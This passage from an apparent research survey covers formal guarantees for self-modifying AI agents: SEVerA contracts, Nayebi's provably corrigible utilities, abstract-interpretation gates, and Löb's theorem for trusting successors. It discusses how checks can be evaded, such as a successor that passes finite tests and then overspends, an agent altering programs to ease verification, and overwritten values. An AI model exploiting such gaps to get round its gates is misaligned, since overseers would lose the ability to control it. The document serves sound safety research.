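The paper gives an example of searching for a formula that fits noisy data. The true formula is √(1.23x) for positive x. The user requires the answer to be at least x^0.8 when x is between 0 and 1, and at least √x when x is above 1. The planner first proposes a straight line, ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects it because some permitted values of a and b violate the requirement. The planner then proposes a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice in these ranges meets the requirement, because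 lowering the exponent from 0.8 makes the power larger when x is below 1, and raising it from 0.5 makes the power larger when x is above 1. Training then finds a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula.

The table compares SEVerA with earlier specialised systems on larger tasks. In the first two tasks, the agent adds annotations to programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, so that the verifier can prove the programs correct. τ²-bench simulates customer service, and GSM-Symbolic contains maths word problems. All figures are percentages.

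| Task | Contract | Earlier system: success | Earlier system: violations | SEVerA: success | SEVerA: fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | Add annotations but leave the program unchanged | 86.9 | 4.0 | 97.0 | 5.1 |
| DafnyBench | Same | 81.6 | 8.2 | 89.1 | 7.9 |
| τ²-bench, retail | Each tool call follows company policy | 42.2 | 0 | 53.6 | 15.6 |
| τ²-bench, airline | Same | 39.4 | 0 | 52.6 | 21.6 |
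| GSM-Symbolic | The answer is a well-formed expression | 44.7 | 2.1 | 66.0 | 2.1 |

SEVerA had no violations on any of these tasks, which the proof already implies if the checkers are correct. The rise in success is more informative. Without the constraints, the same system solved fewer tasks, for example 84.8% on HumanEvalDafny. The researchers think the constraints helped by ruling out shortcuts, such as changing a program to make it easier to verify, and by pushing the planner towards better strategies. Some of the tests were small, however. The airline test had about 40 tasks, so the gain there was about five tasks.

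SEVerA's experiments also provide little evidence about repeated self-modification. The researchers trained a language model's weights only for GSM-Symbolic, where success rose from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. The Dafny tasks used a closed model, and training on τ²-bench would have cost too much. The guarantee relies on the user's checkers and on the stated properties of library functions, which SEVerA doesn't verify.

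These contracts differ in how closely they relate to values. The GSM-Symbolic contract covers only format, so a wrong answer can satisfy it by being a well-formed expression. The Dafny contract forbids a particular way of cheating. The customer-service contract comes closest to expressing a value, because it can stop an agent from giving a refund against company policy. It doesn't make the agent helpful, and SEVerA still failed almost half of the customer-service tasks.

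A contract proved for all weights also holds for a model trained to cause harm. It can therefore include only properties that a checker can enforce on a hostile model's outputs, and can't establish that the model has good aims.

### A guarantee that depends on learning error

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead proves a guarantee for an agent that has learned its values approximately. The values concern corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down, doesn't interfere with its off switch, and creates only successors that do the same.

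The agent plays a game with a human for T rounds. In each round, it can act, wait for approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or switches the agent off. Creating another agent is one of the available actions. The agent's reward in each round is a weighted sum:

R = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0

U₁ rewards waiting for approval, U₂ keeping the off switch available, U₃ telling the truth, U₄ avoiding irreversible effects, and U₅ doing the task. The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for a safety violation. For instance, U₁ is 1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts, so acting without approval costs 2α₁. The most that the agent could gain in return is 2α₃ from truthfulness, α₄ from lower impact and 2Bα₅ from the task, where B is the largest size of U₅. The remaining margin is:

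Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the corresponding margins for lying and for irreversible effects.

Nayebi allows for two errors. The first, ε_model, is the largest error in the learned reward for any round and any history. The other, ε_ctrl, is the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. With a discount factor γ, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each round of delay, they combine into:

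ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)

The probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an irreversible effect at any time in the T rounds is then at most:

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here C = 1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀), where ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ) bounds how much future rewards can affect the current choice. M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

The theorem requires all three margins to be larger than ε₀, which severely restricts γ. Δ₃ is at most α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition therefore implies α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), so γ < 1/9. The agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, which would make it a poor planner for any long task.

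The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is 11 for two rounds and about 1.1 billion for ten. To keep the probability of failure below 1% over ten rounds, ε × C would have to be about 10⁻¹¹. (The theories of self-trust in a later section use another parameter, κ, to deal with long sequences of successors.)

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error in any history. As with statistical gates, a low average error doesn't rule out a serious error in a rare situation, such as the first time someone tries to switch the system off.

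The theorem assumes that every agent the system creates inherits the five utilities exactly. It therefore doesn't show that self-modification preserves the values, and the designers have to ensure this by controlling how the agent creates others. Nayebi proves that if an attacker overwrites the values, no algorithm can decide in general whether the resulting agent will ever violate corrigibility. The question becomes decidable for a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi argues that a randomised test can answer it efficiently. A test based on sampled runs could still miss a violation that occurs once in a trillion runs.

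Corrigibility doesn't ensure good results. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and rules this out only by assuming that the human reliably switches the agent off when its action is likely to be worse than stopping.

Still, these utilities express values more directly than SEVerA's contracts do. U₃, for example, compares what the agent says with the actual state of the world, which a checker may be unable to observe. A contract could make the purchasing agent report its total spending honestly under any weights, because the checker can compare the report with s. But there may be no record to check the agent's explanation of why it chose a particular seller, so the honesty of that explanation would depend on how well the agent had learned to value the truth.

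## Abstract interpretation: bounding what rewritten code can do

The gates described so far mostly rely on a proposer to supply a proof, a contract or test results. A gate could instead analyze the proposed program to determine what it might do. Rice's theorem rules out an exact analysis that works for every program, but a gate can still do this safely by over-estimating the set of possible behaviors.

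### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to every non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. The proof shows that a perfect checker for such a property would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program.

For the spending cap, take any program M and input w, and build this payment routine:

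1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Pay 1,000.

The routine breaks the cap if M eventually stops; otherwise it never reaches step 2 and pays nothing. We could therefore use a perfect checker for the cap to determine whether any M stops on any w. Gumbau Mezquita sets out the general proof, which is the same except that step 2 can be any behaviour that differs from doing nothing in the property being checked.

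Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's behavior, so a checker can still easily decide properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also applies only to methods that give a correct answer for every program, so it doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "unknown".

### Over-estimating on purpose

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) describes it as a general way to prove computing systems correct by soundly approximating their behaviour. Such an analysis computes a set of states that includes every state the program can reach, and perhaps some that it can't. If the set contains no bad states, the program is safe. Otherwise, either the program is unsafe or the analysis has produced a false alarm. According to the overview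 *Abstract Interpretation*, undecidability makes it impossible to design a tool that avoids all false alarms, but some industrial tools produce few or none for particular families of programs and properties.

The method uses two maps. The abstraction map α turns a set of values into a simpler description, and the concretisation map γ turns a description back into all the values it covers. If the descriptions are intervals, then:

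α({0, 70, 95}) = [0, 95]

γ([0, 95]) = all numbers from 0 to 95

Applying both maps adds values such as 50 that were not in the original set. Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2017), in *SEA*, give the standard condition that links the maps, for every set X and description a:

α(X) ≤ a exactly when X ⊆ γ(a)

For intervals, ≤ means "lies inside", so the condition makes α(X) the tightest interval that covers X. Each program step f also needs an abstract version f♯ that works on intervals. It is sound if, for every a:

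f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a))

If f doubles a number, [2, 6] is a sound result for the interval [1, 3]. The interval [0, 10] is also sound but less precise. The interval [2, 5] is unsound because it leaves out 6.

To analyse a loop, the tool starts with an interval for the initial state, applies f♯, and enlarges the interval to cover both the old values and the new ones. It repeats this until the interval stops changing. The final interval, called a fixed point, is an invariant because it includes the initial state and no step leads out of it. The tool finds this invariant without a human or a proposer suggesting it.

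For some loops, the computed intervals never stop growing. If the agent counts its purchases with n := n + 1, the intervals for n are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on. A widening operator forces the analysis to finish by skipping to a larger interval. A common rule replaces any bound that is still growing with infinity, which gives [0, ∞) here. This interval covers every possible count, but the analysis would raise a false alarm if the designers wanted to show that n stays below 1,000 and another part of the program ensured that it did.

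### The purchasing agent in intervals

The payment routine first computes t, the total that the agent would have spent after the purchase:

t := s + c; if t ≤ 100 then s := t

The interval analysis takes two rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s before the purchase | [0, 0] | [0, 100] |
| c, from any planner | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| t = s + c | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |
| t if it passes the test | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
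| s afterwards, whether or not the agent paid | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |

The interval for s is the same before and after the second round, so it is a fixed point and the cap holds. The analysis needs no information about the planner, because [0, ∞) covers every cost that any planner could propose. Installing a new planner doesn't change s, so the result also covers any sequence of planners. (The interface does have to exclude negative costs. A cost of −50 would lower s and let the agent spend the same money twice.)

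The way a programmer writes the routine can affect the result. Suppose the routine tests s + c ≤ 100 and then separately computes s := s + c. After the test, the analysis has both s and c in [0, 100], but intervals can't record that the two add up to at most 100. The analysis therefore puts the new s in [0, 200] and raises a false alarm. An analysis that also tracks relations between variables would avoid the alarm but require more computation. A proposer could also avoid it by storing the sum in a variable t, testing t ≤ 100, and then setting s := t.

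If a modification can rewrite the test, the next payment routine could be any program. The only interval that covers its possible effects on s is then (−∞, ∞), so the analysis gives no bound. The step that limits an unlimited value must therefore stay fixed, but everything that feeds into it can change freely.

The designers can still allow new tests if the gate analyses each one before installing it. The gate would admit a routine only if s stays in [0, 100] whenever it starts there. It would accept a routine with a limit of 50 but refuse one with a limit of 120, which gives [0, 120]. The fixed part is now the gate, including its analyser and the target interval. The analyser also has to track whether the amount paid equals the increase in s, because a routine that paid 25 without recording it would leave s unchanged and pass an interval check.

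### Certificates that cover a range of weights

Interval arithmetic can also cover changes to a neural network's weights. Suppose the planner is a tiny network that receives a number x between 0 and 10 and computes:

h = max(0, w₁x), c = w₂h

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the planner never proposes a cost above 20. The designers expect training to adjust the weights, so they analyse the network with w₁ anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and w₂ in [1.8, 2.2]. Then h is in [0, 11] and c is in [0, 24.2], which certifies that no planner with weights in those ranges proposes a cost above 25. After each round of training, the gate only has to check that both weights are still in range.

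Some harmless updates fall outside the ranges. With w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 2.5, the highest proposal is 22.5. The certificate doesn't cover w₂ = 2.5, so the gate must refuse this update or run a new analysis.

Deeper networks need narrower weight ranges. In a chain of layers that each multiply by 1, allowing every weight to vary by 10% raises the upper bound on the output to about 2.6 times the original after 10 layers and about 117 times after 50. A range wide enough for useful training may therefore make the bound too loose to certify anything of value.

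For a spending cap, checking each output, as SEVerA does, is simpler because it works for all weights. A certificate over weights is more useful when a requirement compares several outputs. For instance, checking one output at a time can't establish that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the proposal. The certificate in the example can, because it shows that raising x by 1 raises c by at most 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42.

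### Programs that write code as text

Many programs build a piece of text while running and then execute it as code. An ordinary analysis has nothing to examine until the text exists. Arceri and Dalla Preda's tool, SEA, treats the text as another value to over-estimate:

1. It represents all the strings that the program might build as a finite automaton, a simple machine that accepts some strings and rejects others.
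2. It keeps the strings that are valid code.
3. It constructs a program that can do anything those strings could do.
4. It analyses the constructed program in the same way as the original.

In one example, a program builds the text "a := a + 1" if x is positive and "b := b + 1" if x is negative, then executes it. TAJS, an analyser for JavaScript, can establish only that the text is some string, and stops with an error. SEA constructs a program that chooses at random between the first statement, the second and neither, then continues the analysis. In another example, a loop writes "x := x + 1" twice. Widening loses the number of repetitions, so SEA constructs a program that may repeat the statement any number of times. This is sound, but SEA can no longer show that x stays small.

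Generated code may generate more code, and SEA guarantees soundness only up to a chosen depth of nesting. Beyond that depth, Arceri and colleagues propose assuming that every variable named in the text could take any value. Their tests, which included 70 programs for measuring speed, used a toy language without procedures or objects.

SEA also has trouble when a loop builds only part of a statement. A loop that keeps adding 5s to "x=5" could produce x=5, x=55, x=555 and so on, and no finite program lists all of these assignments. Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, replace them with a single abstract statement. If the analysis tracks only whether numbers are positive, negative or zero, that statement can be "set x to some positive number", which loses nothing the analysis could have used.

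These methods help less when the text comes from a language model, which can in principle output any string. The automaton then accepts every string, and the constructed program could change any variable it can reach. Any guarantee has to come from limits on what the generated code can reach. If the purchasing agent runs the model's code in an environment where the code can set c but can't access s or the payment routine, the earlier interval analysis applies without any analysis of the text.

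### Machine code that changes its own instructions

At the level of machine code, a program can modify itself by overwriting a single byte. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) gives an example in which the bytes "ff 09" encode an instruction to store the number 9. Another instruction replaces ff with 0c, and the same place in memory now holds a jump to address 9, where the program copies a file. An analysis that ignores the change would wrongly rule out the file copy.

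The method uses a pushdown system, a model with a finite set of control points and a stack that records unfinished procedure calls. Ordinary rules move the system between control points and change the stack. A self-modifying rule removes one rule from the current set and adds another. The stack can grow without limit, but the number of possible rule sets is finite because the designers list every rule in advance.

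One can therefore translate the system into an ordinary pushdown system by recording the current set of rules at each control point. With k rules, there can be up to 2ᵏ such sets. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, avoid the translation. They represent infinitely many configurations with one finite automaton and add transitions to it until no rule produces anything new. On a randomly generated system with 5,050 ordinary rules and 8 self-modifying ones, their method took 23 seconds, while translating the system and using a standard tool took about 26 hours.

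The version with temporal logic, which can express requirements about the order of events, flagged all 892 malware samples in the study and cleared all 19 harmless programs, though 19 is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. The researchers had prepared versions of the malware whose malicious part was reachable only through self-modification, and an analysis that ignored self-modification detected none of them.

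This method requires every possible replacement to be listed in advance, which limits its use on AI agents more than program size does. It could analyse an agent that switches between ten known payment routines, but an agent that writes an eleventh would need a new analysis. The speed tests also used at most 16 self-modifying rules, although the largest malware model had about 52,000 control locations, which is comparable to a moderately large program.

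The program logic of Shao and colleagues doesn't require a list. Before a proof can use an instruction, it must establish that the instruction is currently in memory. Proofs can deal with one region of memory at a time because of the frame rule:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Here {P} C {Q} means running C from a state satisfying P leads to one satisfying Q, and P ∗ R means that P and R describe separate parts of memory. For the purchasing agent, C could be a planner that rewrites itself within its own region, and R could be "the payment routine is intact and s ≤ 100". Once someone proves that the planner stays within its region, the rule implies that R stays true whatever the planner writes there.

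Touili and Ye object that this logic requires people to write invariants by hand. That objection is weaker now than it was in 2019, because AI agents can write most of the proof of an operating-system kernel. Some properties can also be found automatically. In *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* (2016), Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie describe an abstract interpreter that does this for memory-safety properties of self-modifying machine code. They proved it correct with the proof assistant Coq and ran it on several of the examples that Shao and colleagues had verified by hand.

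### The argument that alignment is unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita's case against lasting certification rests on a theorem about the operator that turns a program into its successor, written Φ. The theorem assumes that:

- programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour;
- a program that never produces an output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor;
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

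It then states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves the program's safety status unchanged. This is itself a property of the program's behaviour. It is non-trivial because the program without outputs has it and the safe program that Φ makes unsafe does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the successor remains unpredictable even when the current program is known to be safe. The theorem also covers programs whose current status is unknown, and all the difficulty can come from those programs. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that gives an output for input 0 at most. No successor is safe, so an algorithm can classify every successor correctly by always answering "unsafe".

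For other operators, the stronger conclusion is true. Suppose a program is safe if it halts on input 0, and its successor does on every input what the old program did on input 1. Knowing that a program halts on 0 doesn't reveal whether it halts on 1, so no algorithm can always predict whether the successor is safe. But a designer can turn Φ into a new operator by adding a sound gate. The new operator installs the proposed successor if the gate accepts it and otherwise keeps the current program. It never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem's third assumption fails. The set of permitted changes can be infinite, although Gumbau Mezquita describes such a restriction of Φ as a small, fixed set. For example, the cap still holds if the purchasing agent may install any planner and its behaviour keeps changing forever.

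The paper also argues that any practical checker can be fooled. Its theorem covers checkers that examine a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs and accept if they find nothing wrong. If a gate tests a payment routine on 1,000 purchases, a successor could handle those 1,000 correctly and overspend on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. The paper extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that such a checker can inspect only finitely much behaviour. But the interval analysis finishes after two rounds and covers infinitely many costs, because it examines the code rather than a sample of purchases.

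A similar reply applies to the paper's argument that supervision requires an endless chain of supervisors, because each one must be as general as the system it supervises and must modify itself too. A program that checks proofs can be much simpler than one that finds them, and it doesn't need to modify itself.

### What refusal costs

A gate that refuses whatever it can't verify will refuse some safe changes. Moser and colleagues show that several ways around this fail. In one, the gate only has to find one improvement if the proposer offers any, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the proposer's code. The proposer can offer a program q that scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and make every other candidate a copy of the current program, which scores 0. If the gate picks q, it gets no improvement, and if it doesn't, it misses the only one.

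Letting the gate decide randomly doesn't help either. If a randomised gate always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on each candidate, a computer could simulate all its possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer. That would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. A gate can choose perfectly if it has a time limit and a finite list of candidates, because it can run every candidate up to the limit, but the guarantee then covers only the score within that limit.

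For a spending cap, refusing a rewrite need not limit the agent much. Suppose the gate can't verify that a new payment routine R is safe. The designers can install R behind the old test, which blocks any payment that would take the total above 100. The combination is safe whatever R does. If R is safe, the test never blocks anything, and the agent makes the same payments that R would have made alone. Every safe pattern of payments is therefore still available, and the agent loses only the time needed for an addition and a comparison.

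This works because the test can detect a violation before it happens. Other requirements are harder to enforce. Suppose the designers require every program to finish eventually, with no fixed deadline, and the gate accepts only programs that do. List the accepted programs that take and return whole numbers as g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, and define a new program d by:

d(n) = gₙ(n) + 1

The program d always finishes, but on input n it gives a different answer from gₙ, so it differs from every program on the list. The gate must refuse d and every other program with the same behaviour, however it is written. The gate therefore rules out that behaviour entirely, which can't happen with the cap.

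A deadline removes most of this loss in practice. If the designers stop any program that runs for more than a minute, programs that always finish within a minute behave as before. No similar wrapper exists to ensure that explanations are honest when the agent's records can't confirm them, so the gate must refuse the change unless there is evidence about the program's reasoning.

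## Trusting a successor's proofs: Löb's theorem

When a program will approve later modifications itself, a gate needs evidence about how that program reasons. Suppose the purchasing agent wants to install a successor whose own gate will choose among payment routines that nobody has written yet. The current gate can't analyse those routines, so it can only assess whether the successor will choose soundly among them. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, limits how far an agent can determine this about reasoning like its own.

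### Approving actions without knowing them

The Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is that an agent has to approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and be good at it.

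In the theory of tiling agents, this becomes a rule about language. An agent may mention its successor's actions only inside a quantifier, such as "for every". The purchasing agent can't rely on "my successor will buy paper for 25", but it can rely on this:

For every action a, if my successor takes a, then a is safe.

The agent needs a guarantee over an interface. It knows some condition that the successor meets, such as acting only on proofs of safety, and needs a conclusion that holds for every program that meets that condition. Human designers could sometimes verify each version separately instead of relying on an abstract guarantee, but an agent with a smarter successor can't.

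According to MIRI, the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, doesn't respect this principle. Much of the research therefore studies agents that act on formal proofs. MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone, but considers proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

### Deriving the obstacle

Let T be the theory in which the agent writes its proofs. It might be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Mathematicians can encode proofs and programs as numbers, so even PA can express claims about what T proves. Prov(φ) denotes the statement that T proves φ.

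Suppose the agent acts only if T proves that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. The obvious argument for installing the successor is:

1. The successor takes an action a only if T proves "a is safe".
2. If T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first claim by reading the successor's code. The designers relied on the second claim when they built the original agent. But the agent may act only on what T proves, so T has to prove the second claim too, and this claim has the form Prov(φ) → φ. Martin Löb's theorem states:

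If T proves Prov(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", and a technique of Gödel's guarantees that such a sentence exists.

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so T also proves Prov(L). Together with L, this gives φ, so T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so T proves Prov(L) → Prov(φ).
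3. By assumption, T proves Prov(φ) → φ. So T proves Prov(L) → φ.
4. This last statement is equivalent to L. So T proves L and therefore also Prov(L).
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves φ.

If T proved, for every action, that the action is safe whenever its successor proves it safe, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including emptying the bank account. When φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

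The Löbian obstacle is more surprising than the limits that follow from Rice's theorem, because an agent may be unable to justify replacing itself with an exact copy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so limiting the length of the successor's proofs doesn't easily avoid the obstacle.

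Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved some statement A. The machine can't conclude A until it fetches the proof and checks every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. This is only an inconvenience when the proof exists, but a self-modifying agent has to decide whether to build its successor before the successor has written any proofs.

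### An agent with a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where the obstacle arises in a complete model of an agent. The agent makes an observation o and has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action for each observation. An untrusted program, the suggester, may propose a different action a along with a proof in T that:

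EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

EU stands for expected utility. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes action a if the proof is valid and the default action if it isn't. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as it would by taking the default action, which could be to do nothing.

In this model, self-modification is treated like any other action. Suppose an action a would install a new suggester, verifier and fallback. The suggester must first prove that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one, and then that the new agent will do at least as well as the new fallback. The second proof requires showing that the theorems the new verifier accepts are true. If the new verifier also uses T, Löb's theorem applies. T could prove the required statement only if it also proved that every action is at least as good as the new fallback's, which would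 make the new fallback the worst policy available.

The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, and it also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback, which is to carry on as a Gödel machine with the same theory. It can't prove that this theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. So for all the machine can prove, carrying on might lead it, by luck, to "prove" that it should take the best possible action and then to take it.

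Adding the missing axiom to T would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how similar reasoning could go wrong in practice with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

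An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. A good solution must therefore let an agent trust its successor without letting it wait forever. A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributes the paradox to chains of successors that have no end. If some quantity counts down from each agent to the next, someone eventually has to press the button. Formal proof isn't essential to the paradox, because Fallenstein and Soares report that it also affects a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities. (The next section covers later probabilistic results.)

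### Descending theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that Tₙ's theorems are true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven modifications, the agent reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

To allow an endless series, one could try to define each Tₙ as PA plus axioms stating that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true. The definition looks circular, because each theory refers to the next. Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. But if the axioms cover formulas about all numbers, the theories are inconsistent:

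1. Each theory in the sequence proves that all the later ones are consistent.
2. Let E be the statement that, from some point on, every theory in the sequence is consistent. PA + E proves that some theory in the sequence is consistent and that this theory proves E.
3. PA + E therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes E.
4. T₀ proves E and includes PA, so T₀ is inconsistent too. The same argument applies to every later theory.

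Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be the statement that none of the first n proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction. Tₙ is PA plus an axiom for each formula φ:

ψ(n) → for every x: (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x))

For any particular n, a computer can check ψ(n) by looking at n proofs. So if ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves ψ(n), and an agent that uses Tₙ can use its axioms to approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁.

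These theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let N be the number of the first proof that reaches a contradiction. Then ψ(N) would be false, so T_N would add nothing to PA. T_N's theorems would be true, and so would those of the theory before it, and so on back to T₀. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this from the contradiction's derivation, and would then prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent.

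But the theories prove a false statement about numbers. If ψ(n) held for every n, the condition would make no difference and the sequence would be inconsistent in the way shown above. Each Tₙ can prove this, so it also proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The agent remains certain that such a number exists, even though no number it checks encodes one.

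This could be harmful if V requires the agent to do something. Suppose the agent decides to pay a supplier on the day a search through ZFC's proofs finds a contradiction. Tₙ proves that the supplier will get paid, but the payment never comes. A spending cap is safe from this kind of error if the agent and its environment follow computable rules. If s ever exceeded 100, Tₙ could prove it by computing the run step by step up to that point, so Tₙ would be inconsistent if it had also proved that s never exceeds 100.

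*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein 2013, joint work with Christiano) shows that there is also an endless sequence of theories with no false theorems. Each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true, but only for theorems of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can check ψ for any given k and ℓ. "At every step ℓ, the agent has spent at most 100" has this form. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise total reward, if later rewards count for less and the remaining total eventually becomes negligible.

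One stronger kind of trust is to prove that a successor is 2-consistent, which rules out certain false theorems as well as contradictions. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

### One theory with an unspecified number

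Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's report also presents a solution by Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism, in which every successor can use the same theory. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms never specify. The resulting theory, T_κ, has an extra axiom for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → for every n: (Prov(φ(n, κ)) → φ(n, κ − 1))

Here Prov means provability in T_κ itself. For example, if T_κ proves that the cap will hold for κ steps, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the cap will hold for κ − 1 steps.

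The theorems of T_κ are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction:

- When κ = 0, the extra axioms are trivially true, because they make a claim only when κ > 0. The axioms of PA are true as well, so every theorem is true.
- Suppose every theorem is true when κ = m. When κ = m + 1, the extra axioms claim that whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of m, which is what we have just supposed. The axioms are therefore true when κ = m + 1, and so are the theorems.

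Now let the agent act only if T_κ proves that, after the action, the cap will hold for κ steps, counting the action itself as the first. It can justify installing a successor with the same rule as follows:

1. The agent proves directly that the installation doesn't break the cap. This covers one step.
2. If κ > 0, the successor's next action will come with a proof in T_κ that the cap holds for κ steps from then on. The axiom turns this into κ − 1 steps.
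3. The total is 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.

The successor can use the same argument to install its own successor. An agent loses one step each time it relies on its successor's proofs, and makes up for it with its direct proof about the present step.

The agent can prove "safe for κ steps" in this way, but not "safe for any number of steps". The second statement doesn't mention κ, so it isn't trivially true when κ = 0, where the axiom provides no information. The designers can prove it by reasoning outside the system. They know from the induction that "safe for κ steps" is true for every value of κ, so the cap always holds.

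T_κ also avoids the procrastination paradox if the agent's goal is for someone to press the button within κ + 1 steps. When κ = 0, someone has to press it now. The agent can't prove that κ is above 0, so it can't justify waiting.

The workshop summary *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* accepts that existing solutions deal with both the obstacle and the paradox, but calls them unsatisfactory. One drawback of T_κ is that the designers can reach a conclusion about the agent's safety that the agent can't. This matters little for a guarantee, because the designers are the ones who need the conclusion.

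### Assertible statements

Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility, which means having a perfect rational justification. The logic lets an agent go from A to "A is assertible", but has no general rule for going back. It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. These limits prevent paradoxes. For instance, the logic can refute the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", but it can't then prove that the sentence is not assertible, which would be a contradiction.

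Weaver proves that a theory of this kind can show that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a "box rule", under which "A is assertible" permits any action that A permits. The machine can then act on A as soon as it learns that its assistant has proved A, without checking the proof. If the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on.

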